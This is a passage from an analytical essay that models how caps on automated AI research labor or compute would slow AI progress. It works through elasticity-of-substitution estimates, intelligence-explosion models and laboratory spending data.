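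The forecasters say they based only some of their settings on data and chose the rest by intuition. To estimate how fast taste improves, they used the speed at which AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures, which may be a poor guide to a skill that is hard to measure. Their earlier model left out experiment compute, and including it delayed their forecast of a superhuman coder by about a year. Lifland nevertheless thinks AI will advance faster than the model predicts once it can do all the coding. He puts the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of that point at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. One of his reasons is that a laboratory with vast amounts of labor could move to research that needs less compute.

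If the model is right, the effect of a labor cap depends on which labor it covers. Limiting the number of agents that write code would change little once chips were scarce, much as Epoch's argument implies. It would matter far more to keep the AI systems with the best taste out of research, as Amodei's waiting period would do temporarily.

### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses a numerical example to argue that better labor should help about as much as worse labor hurts, a point also made in the comments on Davidson's note. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of running an H100, a widely used AI chip.

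| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All equal to the median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

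The differences in time stand for differences in speed of thought. AutomatedCorp represents a company that also has one calendar year and 10 million chips, but whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Running these researchers would take about a fifth of its chips.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step up to AutomatedCorp is just as large in speed and ten times larger in headcount, so he expects it to make progress at least 10 times faster, with a best guess of 20 times. He thinks a gain of more than 20 times would probably let the company fit at least three years of AI progress into one.

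He concedes that the two steps are not perfectly symmetrical. Large workforces duplicate effort, which is why he made SlowCorp's staff only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. People can barely get started on a project in a week. Losing the best researchers may hurt more than raising everyone else to their level would help. A company that balances its spending on labor and compute may also lose more from too little labor than it would gain from extra, just as a wheat field suffers more from getting a hundredth of its water than it benefits from getting a hundred times as much.

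This last asymmetry may matter more than Greenblatt thinks. He doubts that it makes a big difference, because compute has already grown so much since AlexNet. But with equal weights on labor and compute and a σ of 0.83, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range, cutting labor to a hundredth slows research about 17-fold, while multiplying it by a hundred speeds research up only sixfold.

Readers of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised other difficulties. One pointed out that today's methods weren't designed for anything close to SlowCorp's ratio of 625,000 chips per researcher. This reader argued that a company that had always had slow researchers and abundant chips would have automated its experiments long ago and would do much better than SlowCorp, but couldn't guess how much better. Another reader thought a 10-fold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold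 one, because 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

A third objection was that the bottleneck is near-frontier experiments rather than compute. One participant replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. Planning a final run of about 10^25 operations might mean giving up a factor of 1,000 in training compute, which the participant equated with a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. In return, AutomatedCorp could run a thousand times as many experiments close to the scale of its final run. The reader who raised the objection agreed that this strategy was plausible.

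A more basic problem is that the thought experiment tests intuitions and contains no data on how research responds to labor. The speed-up of 10 comes from a guess about SlowCorp, and the symmetry argument only carries that guess over to AutomatedCorp. Someone who guessed that SlowCorp would achieve half as much as NormalCorp would get a speed-up of about 2. The comparison is useful against people who think that slower researchers would do great harm to a laboratory but faster ones would hardly help it, since they need to explain the difference. Greenblatt himself thinks that confidence that the benefits of more labor run out near the current level would require real experiments in which a laboratory varied its labor.

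### Davidson's estimate

Davidson says the exact value of σ within his preferred range, about 0.83 to 1, makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the formula, it matters sooner. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labor speeds up research about 32 times if σ is 1 and about 10 times if it is 0.83, though either would be an enormous acceleration.

He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%, and calls this estimate very tentative. An explosion here means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Effective training compute is the amount of compute that today's methods would need to produce an equally capable model. At the rate of software progress that Epoch measured, three- to fourfold a year, that much growth would take eight to eleven years.

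Even Davidson considers such an explosion less likely than not. His figure is the chance that the explosion happens, which also requires that improvements don't become too hard to find. He gives no separate number for the chance that compute fails to prevent it, saying only that there is "a good chance" bottlenecks don't slow an explosion until its late stages. He found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Epoch about the outcome.

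A labor cap would matter a great deal, even without an explosion of that size, if it prevented automated researchers from making software progress five times faster. A fivefold speedup is well within the range that the interviewed researchers guessed, and it is below even the sixfold ceiling that Davidson derived from Epoch's example.

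## How much a cap would slow progress at each degree of substitutability

In the CES formula, how much a labor cap slows progress depends on σ, on how much labor the laboratory would otherwise have used, and on how fast its compute grows in the meantime. So a cap isn't necessarily harmless when labor and compute are complements, even though extra researchers are then little use without extra chips.

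The figures that follow assume a laboratory that starts with one unit of labor and one unit of experiment compute, weighted equally, which gives a research effort of 1. They are calculated rather than measured, and they depend on the weights. If compute had three-quarters of the weight, for example, unlimited labor at σ = 0.5 would raise effort by only a third instead of doubling it. A laboratory's spending shares could replace the equal weights.

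### More labor on the same chips

If the laboratory keeps the same chips and multiplies its labor, its research effort rises to these levels:

| σ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Labor × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

A cap that holds labor at its starting level forgoes the whole gain. At σ = 0.5 that gain is a doubling of effort, which is small compared with the other rows but not negligible. Davidson's note for Forethought gives a range of about 0.45 to 0.87 for economists' estimates of σ in other fields, so 0.5 is near the low end. At the top of that range, the ceiling is about 100 times the starting effort.

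Doubling research effort less than doubles the speed of progress, because some of the work is duplicated. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the time a laboratory needs to reach a given level of algorithmic quality is proportional to 1/F^λ, as long as its effort F stays constant. Suppose λ is 0.6 and a capped laboratory needs a year. A laboratory with a thousand times the labor and the same chips would need about eight months at σ = 0.5, three months at 0.83, six or seven weeks at 1, and less than two weeks at 2.

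The level of the cap matters too. A looser cap might let labor grow tenfold when the laboratory would otherwise have increased it a thousandfold. At σ = 0.5, the laboratory's effort is then only 9% lower than it would be without the cap, so the skeptics' inference holds. But effort is 73% lower at σ = 0.83, where labor and compute are still complements. It is 90% lower at σ = 1 and 98% lower at σ = 2.

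### When compute grows too

Laboratories don't have a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the total number of AI chips, adjusted for their power, grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate a laboratory that kept its share would have ten times the experiment compute in about two years. Its research effort would then depend on what had happened to its labor:

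| σ | Labor held at 1 by a cap | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Labor × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 28 | 60 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 10 | 43 | 300 |

If labor would otherwise have grown tenfold along with compute, the cap reduces effort more when the two are harder to substitute for each other. Without a cap, effort rises tenfold at every σ. With one, it rises only 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5, because there are too few researchers to use the new chips, but 4.3-fold at σ = 2, because the chips can do some of the missing researchers' work. The cap therefore divides effort by 5.5 at σ = 0.5 and by 2.3 at σ = 2.

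The order reverses if labor would have grown a thousandfold without the cap. The cap then divides effort by about 11 at σ = 0.5 and by about 70 at σ = 2. Growth of this size is plausible. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions, and in most of its simulations AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035 and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher.

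In an intermediate case, σ makes no difference. If compute grows tenfold and labor would have grown a hundredfold, the cap divides effort by exactly ten in every row. With equal weights and a balanced start, this happens whenever the factor by which labor would have grown is the square of the factor by which compute grows. The cap reduces effort more at lower σ if labor would have grown by less than that, and more at higher σ if it would have grown by more.

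A cap leaves the laboratory with a lot of chips for its labor instead of a lot of labor for its chips. Complementarity penalizes both imbalances, and they are equally large when uncapped labor grows by the square of the factor by which compute grows. When compute is fixed, that square is one, so any growth in labor exceeds it. This is why the cap in the first table always slowed progress more when labor and compute were closer substitutes.

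As σ approaches 0, research effort depends only on the scarcer input. A cap has no effect while the laboratory has more labor than its experiments can use. Once labor is the scarcer input, each 1% cut in labor reduces research effort by 1%. Growth in compute increases the amount of labor that experiments can use, so a cap that has no effect at first can slow research later. Suppose a cap allows ten times the starting labor and compute grows 3.3-fold a year. The cap has no effect for about two years, after which additional compute no longer increases research effort.

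The change is more gradual at σ = 0.5. If a cap limits a laboratory to ten units of labor instead of a thousand, it reduces effort by 9% when the laboratory has one unit of compute. A regulator who tested the cap in its first year would therefore conclude that it hardly mattered. The reduction grows to about half with ten units of compute and to 90% with a hundred, which would take just under four years to reach at the same rate.

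This argument assumes that more chips mean more useful experiments. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, a laboratory that increases both its experiment compute and its training compute tenfold can run no more of them than before. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't help either, because they make experiments and final training runs more efficient in the same proportion. The first table therefore still applies to this laboratory. A cap stays irrelevant year after year only if labor and experiments are strong complements, the number of useful experiments doesn't grow, and the cap allows at least as much labor as those experiments need.

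### Runaway growth and the pace of progress

Much of the writing on σ is about whether progress would run away in a software intelligence explosion. But a cap can slow progress a great deal even if progress would not have run away without it.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the proportional growth rate of algorithms is θ·A^(φ−1)·F^λ. As before, φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for duplicated effort. With people and chips held fixed, labor eventually grows in proportion to A. Growth becomes runaway if the growth rate keeps rising as A rises.

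- If σ is below 1, research effort F approaches its ceiling. Only the term A^(φ−1) can then keep the growth rate rising, so φ must be above 1.
- If σ = 1, F grows in proportion to A^(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute. The condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1.
- If σ is above 1, labor can eventually carry the research alone, so F grows in proportion to A. The condition is φ + λ > 1.

Whitfill and Wu consider the first condition fairly implausible, because if φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

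*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses median values that correspond to γ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and φ of about 0.75. The quantity that has to exceed 1 for growth to run away is then 0.75 for complements, 1.05 at σ = 1 and 1.35 for substitutes. Growth therefore runs away if σ is 1 but not if σ is 0.99.

Progress is almost as fast at σ = 0.99 as at σ = 1. With equal weights and fixed compute, a thousandfold increase in labor multiplies effort by about 30 at σ = 0.99 and about 32 at σ = 1. The formula imposes a ceiling at 0.99, but the ceiling is about 10^30 times the starting effort, so the laboratory would reach the physical limits of its hardware long before then. We can therefore infer very little from "no runaway growth" about what the next thousandfold increase in labor would do.

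If a labor cap holds total labor fixed and experiment compute is also fixed, F can't grow, so progress runs away only if φ is above 1, whatever the value of σ. Such a cap adds no protection against runaway growth when labor and compute are complements, but it may prevent runaway growth when they aren't.

A fixed cap on the inference compute for automated researchers doesn't stop the feedback loop, because the same chips run more copies as algorithms improve, so labor keeps growing. With Davidson and Houlden's values, halving this compute would slow a fully automated laboratory by about a fifth at first but would not change the condition for runaway growth. To stop the loop, a cap set in chips would have to tighten as software improves.

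*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a different model to separate the pace of progress from whether growth is runaway. By analogy with epidemics, the model defines a reproduction number as the research gain that a better AI system passes on to its successor, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. More research effort speeds up the whole process without changing the number.

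In Burtsev's example, the reproduction number stays below 1, so the feedback is too weak to run away. AI's help still shortens the time to artificial general intelligence from 24 years to about 21, and the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates aren't forecasts.

In the model, a waiting period like Amodei's might also slow progress. When research is very fast, the time an improvement takes to reach the next AI model limits how quickly progress can amplify itself. Burtsev sets this delay at half a year. If a wait added its full length to the delay, a 90-day wait would lower this maximum speed by a third and a 14-day wait would lower it by about 7%. Neither would reduce a reproduction number from above 1 to below 1.

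Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. If they are right, there is no runaway growth for a cap to prevent today, and imposing one would sacrifice productivity gains.

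### Alternatives to the CES formula

The CES formula describes how inputs combine at a given moment, so by itself it leaves out the possibility that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips with models of a given capability.

One can extend Whitfill and Wu's model by letting effective experiment compute grow in proportion to A^δ. If δ is 1, labor and effective experiment compute both grow in proportion to A, so research effort does too at every σ, and the condition for runaway growth becomes φ + λ > 1 even for complements. If δ is between 0 and 1, runaway growth with complements requires φ + δλ > 1, which Davidson and Houlden's median values satisfy when δ exceeds about 0.42. If only near-frontier experiments count, δ is 0 and the original condition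 applies.

The argument about σ is therefore partly about δ, which depends on how small an experiment can be and still be informative. Someone can accept strong complementarity and still expect a software explosion if better algorithms keep reducing the compute that the necessary experiments require. A fixed labor cap would stop that explosion because labor would become the bottleneck.

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1 rather than choosing among values below 1. They simulate the scenario from Forethought's interviews, with 30 AI copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast, but on a fixed stock of chips. In their formula, the extra copies speed up software progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5-fold, for a combined speedup of about 15-fold. The copies contribute less because they duplicate some of one another's work.

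They then weigh this figure against surveys and other estimates, and estimate an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. After that, progress accelerates or slows down depending on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how close the software is to its limits. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten at about 20%. These are years of total progress, half of which they credit to compute, so fitting three of them into one year would take six years' worth of software progress.

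The initial speed-up scales the pace of the whole simulation, so a cap that halved it would make every later stage take twice as long. This may be the most useful result here for anyone designing a cap, since it doesn't depend on whether progress would have kept accelerating without the cap. But the simulation assumes the value of σ at which labor never hits a ceiling, so it can't show how much a cap would matter if such a ceiling existed. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

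*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption that labor is a single quantity. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks, much as Jones and Tonetti do for the whole economy.

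AI can then improve by becoming more capable, which here means able to do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, which means doing more work per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61 in the main calculation. This σ measures how easily research tasks substitute for one another, and therefore how easily AI labor substitutes for human labor. It does not measure whether labor can replace experiments.

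If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labor can't raise research output above about 6 times what the human researchers would produce alone. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. An explosion needs gains in both efficiency and capability. Greater efficiency eventually stops helping unless AI also takes over more tasks, and if AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same amount of AI labor has to cover all of them.

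Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research that must exceed 1. The baseline estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, and efficiency has the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability because the data are poor and the efficiency estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

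In this model too, the effect of a cap depends on what it limits. Inference compute doesn't appear in either requirement, so cutting it slows research without preventing an explosion. Holding the total work of automated researchers fixed would prevent one, because research output can't exceed the sum of human and AI labor. However, Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute and the choice of how to divide chips among their uses, so the model describes a cap's effect only when labor is the constraint and can't be used to test the claim that experiments make the cap irrelevant.

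### How a laboratory could adapt

These calculations all assume that a laboratory accepts the cap and changes nothing else. It would more likely look for other ways to get the work done, and the best way depends on σ.

The most obvious way to offset a cap on automated labor is to hire people, since the cap doesn't limit human labor. Hiring helps most when labor and compute are complements and chips are plentiful. If compute has grown tenfold while labor hasn't grown, hiring enough people to double total labor raises research effort by 83% at σ = 0.5, by 41% at σ = 1 and by 21% at σ = 2. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, so hiring could offset part of a cap. But it can't replace a thousandfold increase in automated labor, and laboratories would compete for the same people.

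A laboratory could also make each permitted agent better. This works at every σ if the cap limits the number of agents, and it helps most where the labor shortage slows progress most. Cunningham and colleagues infer from earlier work by Epoch that one extra point on Epoch's capabilities index is equivalent to having about 16 to 35% more copies of the same agent. At that rate, an agent 10 points better would do the work of 4.5 to 20 of its predecessors. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the estimate is out of date and combines two separate studies. Even so, a limit of 10,000 agents could easily permit several times more labor after one or two new models.

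Faster agents also weaken such a cap. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, a company allowed only one AI copy per former researcher would still make progress 5.5 times as fast if each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. It would lose only the 2.8-fold gain from running 30 copies. A cap on total hours of work, adjusted for speed, would prevent this, but the company could still substitute smarter agents. If better research taste makes every experiment more valuable, as in the AI Futures Project's model, a few excellent agents could help even where adding more ordinary labor no longer would.

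Another response is to use the chips of the idle agents for experiments. Suppose a fully automated laboratory splits its chips equally between its researchers and their experiments, and a cap removes 90% of the researchers. Moving their chips raises experiment compute by 90%. The effort that remains, as a share of the original, is:

| σ | Chips left idle | Chips moved to experiments |
|---|---|---|
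| 0.5 | 18% | 19% |
| 1 | 32% | 44% |
| 2 | 43% | 72% |

Moving chips therefore recovers almost none of the loss when labor and experiments are strong complements, but about half of it at σ = 2. Substitution works in both directions, so anyone who believes that automated researchers can do without many experiments should also expect laboratories to work around a cap on researchers by running more experiments.

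Brute-force search is the extreme case of this. A program tries thousands of variations of an algorithm and keeps whatever works, and researchers put little thought into which ones it tries. At σ = 2, a laboratory with no labor would keep a quarter of its original research effort, and with ten times the compute it would have 2.5 times the original. At σ = 1 or below, it would have none. In practice, someone still has to decide what to search for and how to score the results.

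Search also makes it harder to define what a cap covers. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that uses language models and found changes that cut the training time of such models by 1%. A regulator would have to decide whether such a system counts as an automated researcher or a computer experiment. If it counts as an experiment, a laboratory could relabel much of its automated labor as experiments.

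### Whether to cap labor, compute or both

If σ is unknown, the safest single cap is on whichever input would otherwise grow faster. Suppose labor would grow a thousandfold and compute tenfold. A cap that holds labor at 1 keeps research effort between 1.8 and 4.3 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. A cap that holds experiment compute at 1 does about as well at σ = 0.5, where effort reaches 2.0. But at σ = 2, effort under that cap reaches 266, compared with about 300 without a cap. If compute would grow a thousandfold and labor tenfold, the results for the two caps would be swapped.

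This comparison assumes equal weights, but researchers' guesses imply widely different weights and are too imprecise to set a cap by. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for an earlier forecast thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. At σ = 1, that gives compute a weight of about 22%, so a compute cap would achieve little. By the same formula, the Gemini researcher's guess that ten times the compute would mean five times the speed gives a weight of about 70%. A single weight fits both guesses in the CES formula only if labor and compute are almost perfect substitutes. More likely, the guesses are rough or concern different things, since the Gemini figure probably covers final training runs as well as experiments.

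Capping both inputs removes most of the dependence on σ and stops a laboratory from moving chips from one use to the other. But it restricts research even where one cap would have been enough, and a laboratory would still want to hire people and improve its agents.

A joint cap defined only in chips would also leave the feedback loop intact, since the software running on the permitted chips would keep improving. To break the loop, the labor part of the cap would have to count the work agents do, adjusted for quality and speed. Nobody yet has a good measure of that.

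Holding labor fixed may not be enough to stop the feedback loop if σ is above 1 and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Experiments could then keep the loop going without any more labor, provided φ + δλ is above 1. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to reduce the allowance of experiment compute as algorithms improved.

Tadepalli proposes limiting the growth of efficiency itself. At the baseline estimate, a 6% reduction in the return to efficiency research would rule out an explosion in the model, however fast capability grew. The small figure is a little misleading, because the necessary reduction would be 50% if the true return were 2 instead of 1.07. A regulator could also measure efficiency only after the fact, because research produces it, often as a by-product of other work. Limits on labor and compute at least apply to things a laboratory has to use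 before it makes a discovery.

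## What laboratory spending says about substitutability

A regulator choosing between a cap on labor and a cap on compute would want to know σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. So far, the only attempt to measure it in AI laboratories is Whitfill and Wu's study of four companies. They estimate σ at about 2.58 if researchers need raw compute, and about −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, if researchers need near-frontier experiments. With equal weights on labor and compute, a laboratory that multiplied its labor by a thousand without adding chips would do about 330 times as much research if σ were 2.58, and no more if it were 0.

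### How prices could reveal σ

Since 2014, the price of computing has fallen steeply compared with researchers' pay. A laboratory that minimizes its costs should have responded by using more compute per employee, and the size of the response gives σ. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the line

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where K is experiment compute, H is the number of staff, w is average pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope is σ. Each company gets its own constant, so a company that has always used a lot of compute per person doesn't distort the slope. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that AI systems contributed no research labor before 2025, which let them treat staff as the whole of labor.

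The other version uses near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, which brings training compute T into the equation:

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln T + constant

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Whitfill and Wu count 27 company-years, but the ranges they list add up to 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a company database. For training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for the models each company released in a year. The price of compute is the cost per operation of renting the chips each company was probably using. They had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute.

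They ran both versions on several variants of the data, with these estimates of σ (standard errors in parentheses):

| Data | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages used as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
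| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Allowing for mistakes in the data roughly doubles the standard errors for the full dataset, to 0.66 and 0.42. Both estimates are still more than two standard errors from 1. But the raw-compute estimate for 2020 onward, the period most like the present, is less than one standard error above 1, so it doesn't rule out complements.

### Why the same records give opposite answers

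Suppose that over several years pay stays the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, headcount grows fivefold, and both experiment compute and the final training run grow 2,000-fold. These numbers are invented, but they roughly reproduce the raw-compute estimate. Experiment compute per employee grows 400-fold while labor becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute, so σ is ln 400 / ln 10, or about 2.6. The laboratory now spends 200 times as much on experiment compute but only 5 times as much on pay. In this model, compute's share of the budget can rise as compute gets cheaper only if compute and labor are substitutes.

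We can instead count near-frontier experiments. Compute for the final run has grown as much as experiment compute, so the laboratory can run as many of these experiments as before, or a fifth as many per employee. Each one needs 2,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 200 times as much. Experiments became more expensive and took a larger share of the budget, which happens only when experiments and labor are complements. The same arithmetic now gives a σ of ln 5 / ln 200, or about 0.3.

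The laboratory spends the same money in both calculations, but what it bought became ten times cheaper in one and 200 times more expensive in the other. Spending records alone can't show which price change occurred.

When Whitfill and Wu posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, they said they would pick the version with near-frontier experiments if they had to choose. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. They admitted that this reasoning was far from conclusive. The later paper leaves the choice open and notes that the data for the raw-compute version are better.

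A commenter who agreed with this account of the two results also pointed out that experiment compute per employee had not grown much since 2018, so the evidence that laboratories were spending heavily on increasingly expensive experiments came largely from the early years.

### The assumption that experiments use a third as much compute as training

Whitfill and Wu got the one-third figure from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. But OpenAI's "training" category seems to include much more than final training runs. Epoch AI took the reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, and doubled the research figure because OpenAI had spread that cost over several years, for a total of about $5 billion in research and development. Epoch AI then used chip numbers, run lengths and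 rental prices to estimate what OpenAI had paid for the final runs of the models it released from about spring 2024 to spring 2025.

Those final runs cost about $500 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) later extended the comparison to Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. Final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. At OpenAI, the rest of that compute cost about nine times as much as the final runs.

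The "everything else" includes some spending on things other than experiments, such as generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, so their share of the computing is smaller than their share of the money. Even so, the assumed ratio is probably too low by a factor of ten or more.

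If K were too low by the same factor every year, the error wouldn't change the slope, because multiplying K by a constant just moves the whole line up. Whitfill and Wu gave this answer to a commenter who had calculated that their method put OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, when OpenAI was known to have spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. They accepted that such a gap should make people less confident in their estimates.

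The main danger is that the ratio changed over time, as it seems to have done just after the data end. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

A changing ratio would be a much bigger problem for the experiments estimate. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on K/T, and Whitfill and Wu set K/T to one third everywhere, so their data contain no variation in the input whose effect they wanted to measure. Since K is T/3, training compute appears on both sides of the second equation, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute. Headcount hardly moved with prices, so σ came out near 0. If, at a given level of training compute, K/T actually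 rose by 1% whenever labor became 1% more expensive relative to compute, the estimate would be 0.90 instead of −0.10.

This also weakens their reason for preferring the experiments version. Any error in the training compute figures enters both sides of the equation, so adding training compute would tend to change the result even if raw compute were the right input.

The raw-compute estimate is more robust. In the invented example, σ would be 3.1 instead of 2.6 if K/T had tripled over the period, and 2.1 if it had fallen to a third. For σ to be as low as 1, K/T would need to have fallen to a fortieth of its initial value.

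### Pay, headcounts and better algorithms

Good pay data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit and published accounts. For other companies and years, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. A commenter pointed out that AI companies pay their employees mainly in equity, which was worth hundreds of times more than in 2017. If true pay in the invented example had tripled while measured pay had not changed, labor would have become 30 times as expensive relative to compute, and σ would be about 1.8 instead of 2.6.

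The headcounts mix researchers with sales, product and support staff. This doesn't bias the estimate of σ if researchers are a constant share of employees. But OpenAI and Anthropic have built large commercial businesses since ChatGPT, so that share may have fallen. If so, compute per researcher has grown faster than compute per employee, and the true σ is higher than the raw-compute estimate.

Laboratories also choose staff and compute together for reasons other than price. An advance that lets each researcher make good use of more chips would raise both pay and compute per person, which would look like substitution in the regression. To guard against this, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, relying only on differences in pay that followed local wages. The results barely changed. But local wages predict the relative price only weakly when the equation includes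 training compute, so this check provides little support for the experiments estimate.

The most damaging objection to the raw-compute estimate was that it left out improvements in algorithms. If better software lets the same chips do more experiments, the price of useful compute has fallen even faster than the rental price. Whitfill and Wu acknowledged the omission. They reran the regression, assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, and got a σ of 0.89. The paper's appendix gives the same number for the adjusted price of compute and describes the results as "qualitatively similar". But the raw-compute estimate of 2.58 is above 1 and 0.89 is below it, so with the adjustment, compute and labor are mild complements, or close to the borderline.

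With equal weights and a σ of 0.89, unlimited labor could raise research effort to at most roughly 300 times its starting level, so a labor cap would still forgo large gains. In theory, the correction doesn't change the experiments estimate, because final runs come to need less compute too. One author wondered, however, whether a laboratory might stop making its models more capable for a while. Each improvement in algorithms would then reduce the compute needed for full-scale experiments.

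Given these objections, the raw-compute estimate is around 1 or above, with a wide margin of error, and the experiments estimate has very little support from data. Near-frontier experiments may still be important, but laboratory spending hasn't shown how well labor can replace them.

Whitfill and Wu also agreed with a commenter that σ may change as the industry grows. If it starts above 1 and later falls below it, automated labor could speed up research at first, until a shortage of compute held it back. In that case, a labor cap would matter most in the early stage.

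### How the budget affects the ceiling

A laboratory's spending is better evidence about the weights in the CES formula than about σ. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a laboratory divides its money to get the most research, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage gain in research from 1% more of that input. When labor and compute both start at 1, compute's share of spending is therefore its weight, γ.

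In 2024, OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1,000 million on research compute, which gives compute a weight (γ) of 1,000/1,700, or 0.59. The ceiling on gains from unlimited labor is γ^(1/ρ), which falls from 32 with equal weights to (1/0.59)^5, or about 14, at the bottom of Davidson's range for σ, about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2). This modest change in the weight more than halves the most that extra labor could achieve, and therefore the most that a cap on labor could prevent.

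The figure of 14 is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on what counts as research spending. If the $700 million covers only salaries, and salaries are 40% of total pay as Whitfill and Wu assumed, then labor cost $1,750 million. Compute could be the reported $1 billion, the $2 billion that Epoch AI estimated, or the $4.5 billion that went to everything except final runs. At the same σ, the ceilings are:

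| Compute included | Labor costs $700 million | Labor costs $1,750 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 14 | 157 |
| $2 billion | 4.5 | 23 |
| $4.5 billion | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill tried to settle on one weight. They counted only research staff, included equity and used a broader measure of research spending, which gave compute a share of about 75%. That share puts the ceiling at about 4. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of developing models, which would put the ceiling at 7 or 8. Most of these figures suggest that Davidson's equal weights overstate how much labor can do if σ is below 1.

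The weight on compute matters even if there is no ceiling. At σ = 1, a thousandfold increase in labor multiplies research effort by 32 if labor and compute have equal weights, but by only 10 if compute has a weight of two-thirds.

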